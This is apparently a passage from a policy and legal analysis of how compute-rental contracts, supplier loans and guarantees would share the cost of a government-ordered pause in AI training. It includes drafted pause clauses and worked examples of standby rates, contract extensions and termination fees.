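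States have less freedom, because the Constitution forbids them to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". But in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners more time to save their homes from foreclosure during the Depression. The law was temporary, and borrowers had to pay a reasonable rent in the meantime. A state law that suspended compute payments for a year would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it also made labs pay something during that year. A law that cancelled the debts outright would be much less likely to survive.

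A state law might also not apply to the most important contracts. If California suspended the payments, a supplier could argue that New York law governs its agreement. A state could avoid the constitutional problem by covering only contracts signed after the law passed, but that would give Anthropic no relief from the $900.9 billion it has already committed.

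## Contract terms that would make a pause affordable

A lab and its supplier can decide who pays for a pause when they sign their contract, without waiting for Congress. Under the terms below, the lab in the invented contract would pay $768 million during a one-year training ban instead of $1.2 billion. But a cut of that size would breach the tests in one of CoreWeave's loans, so a pause clause will work only if the supplier's lenders accept it.

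Nobody appears to have published a model clause for an AI pause. The closest thing is a guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026). It advises the parties to list the events they fear, such as government moratoriums, and to state whether relief extends to take-or-pay payments and to the supplier's loans, but it doesn't provide the wording. The clauses below are new drafts, and lawyers would have to adapt them to a real contract.

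This section uses the same example as before, a five-year contract at $100 million a month with 42 payments left when the pause begins. The lab uses 60% of the cluster for training and 40% to serve customers, so it pays $60 million a month for capacity that would sit idle under a training ban. The pause lasts either 3 or 12 months.

### What counts as a pause

> A Pause is a period in which a Binding Order, an Official Request or a Joint Halt stops the Customer from training models on the Capacity. A Pause qualifies whether or not either party could have foreseen it.

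Without the words about foreseeability, a supplier could cite years of public warnings about AI to argue that a pause was foreseeable. Kilpatrick's *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*, another law firm's guide, similarly questions whether builders can still call official action against data centers unforeseeable when hostility to them is so common. It also notes that force majeure clauses commonly exclude delays in official approvals. If governments licensed large training runs, that exclusion could remove most of a lab's protection.

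| Trigger | Definition | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Binding Order | A law, court order or agency order that forbids the training, or an agency's refusal or delay of a licence the training requires | All the terms below |
| Official Request | A written request to stop training from the head of a government agency | All the terms except termination, for up to 90 days |
| Joint Halt | A public, written agreement to stop training among labs that carry out most frontier training | Standby rate for up to 90 days, if the lab accepts an extension at the full original fee |

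A supplier will resist granting relief for government requests and joint halts, because a lab can refuse a request and helps write any agreement with its rivals. The shorter limits are meant to address that concern. If a request is secret, like the one the NSA made about cryptography research, the lab might be unable to disclose it. The contract could let an independent lawyer with a security clearance read the request and confirm it to the supplier. No clause can remove the antitrust risk of a joint halt, since the law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

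### Suspended fees and a standby rate

> Relief under this clause applies to fees, despite any term that makes them payable in all events. During a Pause, the Customer pays 40% of the fee for Idle Capacity and the full fee for other Capacity. The Customer pays nothing for Capacity that the Supplier cannot provide. The Supplier will credit any fees the Customer has paid in advance.

The first sentence is the most important, because force majeure clauses like OpenAI's don't excuse payment. The third sentence protects a lab during a compute shutdown order. OpenAI's fees already stop completely under such an order, so a carelessly drafted standby clause could leave OpenAI worse off than it is now.

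Each month, the lab in the example would pay $40 million for the capacity it still uses and $24 million (40% of $60 million) for the idle part, so its bill would fall from $100 million to $64 million. Over 3 months it would pay $192 million instead of $300 million, and over 12 months $768 million instead of $1.2 billion. The 40% rate is an assumption, set well above the rates Shell paid for idle rigs in 2010 because cloud companies have heavy debts.

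Lower monthly bills don't help a lab that has already paid. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes CoreWeave's managers as saying that customers prepaid on 70% of this year's deals, sometimes up to the full value of the contract. The supplier has probably spent that money on chips, so it could more easily give the lab extra months at the end than a refund. A lab that prepays everything should therefore care most about the extension.

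The contract also has to define idle capacity. One workable measure is the share of the cluster that the lab used for training in the six months before the government announced the pause, minus any part it later switches to other work. Because the measure uses that earlier period, a lab would gain nothing by relabeling its machines as training machines after the announcement.

### Extra months at the end

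> The term for Idle Capacity extends by the length of the Pause. The fee for the extra months is the market rate when they begin, but no more than the original fee.

The price of the months added to the end of the contract matters as much as the standby rate. Suppose that similar chips rent for half the original price by then. After a 12-month pause, the lab would pay $720 million at the original fee for extra capacity worth $360 million. That $360 million overpayment plus the $288 million in standby fees would bring its loss to $648 million. With no relief at all, it would have lost $720 million in fees for idle machines. The arrangement would therefore save it only $72 million, though it would also postpone some payments by several years.

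If the extra months were billed at the market rate instead, the lab would lose only the $288 million in standby fees, and the supplier would lose the other $432 million. If they were billed at 75% of the original price, the lab would lose $468 million and the supplier $252 million.

An extension at the original price saves the lab money only if the old chips still rent for a larger share of that price than the standby rate, which is 40% in the example. Cloud companies are optimistic that they will. Nick Robbins, a CoreWeave executive, told a panel hosted by The Information that much older Nvidia chips still earn strong returns. A lab could reasonably respond that a supplier this confident in old chips should accept the market rate for them during the extension.

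### Other uses and resale

> During a Pause, the Customer may use Idle Capacity for any lawful purpose or resell it. The Supplier may reject a buyer only on legal, security or credit grounds. The Customer pays the standby rate plus half of what it earns from that capacity, up to the full fee.

The right to resell would remove the kind of restriction that OpenAI accepted from CoreWeave. The revenue share addresses the risk that a standby rate alone would encourage a lab to leave useful machines idle.

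Suppose the lab could earn $10 million a month from extra customers by using a third of its idle capacity. That third normally costs $20 million a month, or $8 million in standby fees if left idle. If the lab paid the full fee to use it, it would lose a net $10 million a month, so it would do better to leave the machines off. With the revenue share, it would pay the $8 million standby fee plus half of the $10 million in revenue, for a total of $13 million and a net cost of $3 million. The supplier would receive $13 million instead of $8 million.

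### Leaving after a long pause

> If Binding Orders cause Pauses totalling 180 days in any 12 months, the Customer may end this agreement for the Idle Capacity. The Customer must then pay 40% of the remaining fees for that capacity if it ends the agreement in the first two years of the term, 30% in the third, 20% in the fourth and 10% in the fifth.

The clause counts total days, so repeatedly lifting and reimposing a ban would not restart the count, whereas it could under OpenAI's 30-day right. Terms.Law advises customers to choose the number of days before any dispute arises.

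In the example, the lab could leave after six months, at the start of the contract's third year. By then it would have paid $144 million in standby fees. To leave, it would also have to pay 30% of the $2.16 billion in fees for the idle capacity over the remaining 36 months, or $648 million. The total of $792 million is more than the $720 million it would waste in a 12-month pause with no relief, and the lab would also lose the machines.

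The right to leave mainly protects a lab against an open-ended ban. If the ban lasted for all 42 remaining months, a lab with no relief would pay $2.52 billion for idle machines. A lab with this clause should leave only if it expects the ban to last at least another 27 months, because that is how long standby fees of $24 million a month would take to reach the $648 million cost of leaving.

### Notice and proof

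> The Customer must notify the Supplier within 10 business days of learning that a Pause affects the Capacity. Late notice delays relief but does not cancel it. The Customer must provide its training schedules from before the Pause and monthly usage records. Relief applies to the extent that the Pause idles the Capacity, even if other causes contribute. A notice under this clause is not a refusal to perform.

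Several of these sentences are meant to avoid the problems that defeated two earlier force majeure defenses. International Minerals lost because it gave poor notice, and Tullow lost because its failure to perform had a second cause. The final sentence is included because Quinn Emanuel warns that a court may treat a mistaken force majeure notice as a refusal to perform, which could let the supplier terminate.

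The firm also recommends that a notice separate the duties an event has prevented from those it has only delayed or left unaffected. A lab should therefore claim relief for the idle 60% of the cluster and confirm that it will keep paying in full for the other 40%.

### The three outcomes compared

The table assumes the lab finds no other use for the idle capacity. It measures the supplier's lost income against the $4.2 billion it expected over the 42 months, before counting any rent from new customers.

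| Terms | Pause | Lab pays during the pause | Lab pays over the original term | Supplier's lost income over the original term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 3 months | $300 million | $4.2 billion | None |
| No relief | 12 months | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion | None |
| 40% standby rate and extension | 3 months | $192 million | $4.092 billion | $108 million |
| 40% standby rate and extension | 12 months | $768 million | $3.768 billion | $432 million |
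| Termination after six months | 12 months | $1.272 billion | $2.472 billion | $1.728 billion |

The lab could not use the termination right in a 3-month pause. In the 12-month pause, the $1.272 billion consists of six monthly payments of $64 million, the $648 million fee, and six monthly payments of $40 million for the capacity the lab keeps. The lab then pays $40 million a month for the last 30 months, or $1.2 billion.

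After the original term, the extension would bring the supplier up to $180 million in the shorter pause, or up to $720 million in the longer one. After a termination, the supplier would need a new customer. If it could rent out the machines at half price for the last 30 months, it would earn $900 million and its loss would fall to $828 million.

### What the supplier's lenders would need

A supplier willing to accept these losses to keep a good customer might still be unable to agree, because it has promised the customer's payments to its lenders. Squire Patton Boggs' *Making GPUs Work for You* compares chip rental to liquefied natural gas, where sellers historically needed rigid take-or-pay contracts to finance their plants.

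Cape Fear Advisors read seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the cash from each deal goes first to repay that deal's own loan. Under one of the loans, the repayment schedule stays the same even if the customer's contract weakens. If one lab paid less, the lenders to that deal would therefore quickly have a problem, even if CoreWeave's other customers were paying in full.

If the supplier in the example had the same loan as CoreWeave has for OpenAI's March 2025 deal, its income during a pause would be 64% of the projection, but the loan requires 85% over three months. Reaching 85% would require a standby rate of 75%, since $40 million plus 75% of $60 million is $85 million. The lab would then save $15 million a month, or $180 million over a year, instead of $432 million.

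A 3-month pause would just fit within the loan's limit on covering shortfalls with new equity, which is three months out of four:

- At the end of the pause's second month, the supplier would have collected $228 million over three months and would need $255 million, so it would have to add $27 million.
- At the end of the third month, it would have $192 million in fees and the $27 million already added, so it would need another $36 million.
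- A month after the pause, it would still need to count that equity, but it would not have to add any more.

The supplier would need $63 million in total. It could not get through a 12-month pause this way because it would run out of permitted months. Based on CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, a 3-month pause would require roughly $770 million of equity if every customer paused on the same terms and every loan had the same test. CoreWeave has said it won't issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, which would make that money harder to raise.

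From October 2027, the OpenAI loan also requires CoreWeave to keep its debt service coverage ratio (the cash available divided by the payments due to lenders) at 1.40 or higher. A supplier whose income fell to 64% of its previous level would need to have started with a ratio of about 2.2 to meet this test, ignoring operating costs.

Extending the customer's contract doesn't solve the lenders' problem if the added fees arrive after the loan is due. CoreWeave must repay this loan by August 21, 2030, and the OpenAI deal runs to October 2030, so nearly all the fees from an extension would come too late. A newer CoreWeave loan might be easier to adapt. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) says that earlier loans relied on customer contracts lasting until the debt matured, and presents the new one as an exception. If the customer contracts end before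 the debt does, an extension could bring in fees while CoreWeave still owes money.

The loan therefore needs its own pause clause:

> During a Pause, the projected fees in every financial test are the fees due under the customer's pause clause. The Borrower may postpone principal that it cannot repay because of the Pause, for no longer than the Pause lasts.

Lenders would charge more for a loan with a pause clause. CoreWeave's 2025 loan costs 4 percentage points more than SOFR, a benchmark interest rate, and CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, sets a margin of 4.5 points. If a pause clause added half a point to the rate on a $3 billion loan, it would cost the supplier $15 million a year. Replacing an existing loan could cost more. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $3.1 billion under the 2026 agreement and repaid it ahead of schedule in the second year, it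 would owe a 2% premium, or $62 million.

A supplier's lender has little reason to agree to fee relief if the customer is a rich lab. Anthropic, for example, could pay full fees for a year. The lender has more reason to agree if the lab is financially weaker, since 64% of the fees is more than a bankrupt lab would pay. But a lender that doubts a lab's finances will also worry most about giving it another way to pay less.

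### Whether today's guarantees would survive a pause

Lenders already ask financially stronger companies to back some AI contracts. TeraWulf, a data center developer, is building a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, that Anthropic has leased for 20 years for about $19 billion. Google agreed in November to support those leases. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) says the support is meant to let TeraWulf borrow against the rent. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that investors remained nervous about who would pay before the first tenant moved in.

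An earlier agreement gives a good idea of how such a guarantee works. In August 2025, Google backed a lease that Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, had signed with TeraWulf in New York State. Under TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), Google's duties begin if Fluidstack fails to pay rent or becomes insolvent. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and make a choice:

- It can take over the lease and pay the rent itself.
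- It can let the lease end and pay a termination fee, but only after the first six years, or if the installed machines can draw less than half of the planned power.
- If Fluidstack is solvent, it can put off the decision and cover the unpaid rent in the meantime.

The agreement has no exception for government orders, so Google would probably still have to pay if a training ban left Fluidstack unable to afford its rent. Google's obligation to take over the lease depends on whether the installed machines can draw half the planned power. Switching them off during a pause would not release Google from that obligation, but a pause that began before they were installed might.

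Brinsa describes a similar condition that could affect Anthropic in Kentucky. Google can't withdraw in the first six years if its own TPU chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic's rent starts in stages from late 2027. If a ban delayed the installation of those chips, Google might be able to withdraw just when TeraWulf's lenders needed it to stay.

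Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, reports that Google's support would also end if Anthropic earned an investment-grade credit rating. If a pause came after that, TeraWulf's bondholders could have only Anthropic to rely on.

A pause clause would create a new gap in guarantees like these. If a lease lowered the rent to a standby rate during a pause, a tenant who paid that rate would not be in default, so Google would owe nothing. The landlord would lose the rest of the rent even though a much richer company had guaranteed the lease. If the tenant ended the lease under a termination clause without having missed any rent, TeraWulf's agreement with Google would end too. A lender relying on Google would want the guarantee to cover income lost through these clauses as well as unpaid bills.

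Some companies have promised to buy unsold computing power instead of guaranteeing rent. The cloud company Nebius (2026) says Meta will buy up to $15 billion of additional available capacity at some of its upcoming clusters. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius told The Information's panel that the commitment lets Nebius use Meta's credit. Nvidia has made a similar $6.3 billion promise to CoreWeave.

| Promise | Training ban | Compute shutdown order |
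|---|---|---|
| Google's guarantee of Fluidstack's rent | Covers rent that Fluidstack owes and doesn't pay | Covers rent only if the lease keeps it due |
| Meta's promise to Nebius | Covers unsold capacity, but Meta would face the same ban | Nebius would have no working capacity to sell |
| Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave | Covers unsold capacity, but probably not machines a lab has reserved and left idle | CoreWeave would have no working capacity to sell |

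Both purchase promises would probably remain binding during a training ban, since Meta and Nvidia could still pay. They could help a supplier replace one lost customer, but they couldn't make up for a loss of demand across the whole market. Meta would have idle training machines of its own, and a long ban would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's promise is also worth less than 5% of the backlog that EconoTimes reports for CoreWeave.

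### A way out of a bad bargain

Suppliers will worry that labs would welcome a pause, or lobby for one, to escape contracts they regret. Hsiao (2026) writes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could ease the labs' finances, but that public evidence does not show that cost pressure motivated this year's calls for one. The concern is reasonable even if every lab has been sincere so far, because a five-year contract will outlast the market conditions in which the lab signed it.

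The termination right is the easiest term to misuse. Suppose that, in the example, the market price of computing power halves before the lab leaves. The lab could pay the $648 million fee and rent equivalent machines elsewhere for $30 million a month, or $1.08 billion over 36 months. Its total cost would be $1.728 billion, compared with $2.16 billion if it stayed, so leaving would save it $432 million even if the ban ended the next day. In general, leaving saves money whenever the percentage drop in the market price is larger than the fee as a percentage of the remaining payments.

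The parties could remove that temptation by adding a sentence:

> For 12 months after leaving, the Customer must offer to rent the released Capacity at the original fee before renting training capacity elsewhere.

A lab that had no use for the machines would lose nothing under this rule. The standby rate is harder to abuse, because the lab still pays $24 million a month for machines it isn't using and is bound to the contract afterwards. Requiring labs to provide old training schedules also makes abuse harder, since a lab could not claim relief for machines it had already planned to stop using for training.

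### The price of relief

If suppliers and lenders take on more risk, they will charge more for computing power, but a rough estimate suggests the increase could be modest. If there is a 5% chance each year of a 12-month training ban, the supplier's expected loss from the standby terms is 5% of $432 million, or $21.6 million a year. Adding $15 million of extra interest brings the total to $36.6 million, about 3% of the $1.2 billion annual fee. At a 20% chance, the total would be $101.4 million, or more than 8% of the fee.

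A supplier might ask for much more than these averages, because a rare loss can bankrupt it. Anthropic could sensibly decline to pay, since it has enough cash to survive a year's ban and could save the money. A smaller lab might find 3% a good price for avoiding bankruptcy. Suppliers already charge for flexibility. Anthropic, for example, pays high prices for short-term computing.

Labs can also reduce their exposure by committing to less at once. The International Bar Association's *Pop goes the compute?* describes construction contracts in which a data center's owner orders each new phase, perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts, under terms agreed in advance, and can pause or reshape the phases. A lab that bought computing power this way would owe nothing for phases it had not yet ordered, but it would have no guarantee of getting scarce chips.

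A pause clause would change who has reason to oppose a pause, even if it didn't change prices. A lab that pays full fees for idle machines has a strong financial incentive to lobby against a training ban. The standby terms would shift some of that incentive to cloud companies and their banks, which have less influence over whether labs stop but may have as much influence over legislators.

### When every lab pauses at once

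The hardest objection to these terms is that a right to resell idle capacity would be worth little under a national ban. A lab that paused alone might recover $48 million of the $60 million a month its capacity costs, but if every lab were trying to resell, it might recover only $6 million. Suppliers who lost customers would also struggle to replace them.

Private insurance has the same weakness. Suppose an insurer covers ten contracts like the example and charges each supplier its expected loss of $21.6 million a year. If bans affected labs separately, the insurer would face a claim of $432 million about once every two years and could pay it from premiums. A national ban would produce ten claims at once, worth $4.32 billion, or 20 years of premiums. An insurer would therefore charge far more, set a low limit on claims or exclude government bans.

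Existing insurance policies might not fill the gap either. Quinn Emanuel advises developers to check that events triggering relief under a contract also trigger their insurance instead of voiding it. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes AI financing as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments, in which one failure can expose both lenders and insurers to losses.

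Labs could pay a small levy on their computing bills into a shared fund. A 1% levy on Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026 would raise $707 million. If five labs of that size contributed, the fund would have about $7 billion after two years. That could cover 90 days of idle computing for one lab, which would cost Anthropic $6.4 billion on the lower estimate. It could not cover a year-long ban on all five labs, because idle computing might cost Anthropic alone $25.8 billion to $51.6 billion.

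Only a government could readily finance a loss that large, and it would also control how long the ban lasted. Loans might cost it less than grants. In the example, the supplier receives $36 million less each month during the pause, so the government could lend it that amount, or $432 million over a year, and be repaid from revenue during the extension. The government would recover its money with interest if the extra months brought in the full $720 million, but would be $72 million short before interest if they brought in only $360 million.

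A 40% standby rate during a year-long ban would leave a gap of roughly $15 billion to $31 billion for Anthropic's suppliers alone. Taxpayers might object to lending so much to protect cloud companies and their banks. The government could ask for something in return, as Google did. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* reports that Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf when it raised its support for Fluidstack's leases to $3.2 billion.

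A government that has to finance a pause might hesitate to order one, even when it is needed. Officials could reduce that risk by setting up the guarantee before any emergency and paying the first losses from the labs' levy. They could also limit public support to contracts with a standby rate and matching loan terms, so that labs, suppliers and lenders would each bear part of the cost before taxpayers did.
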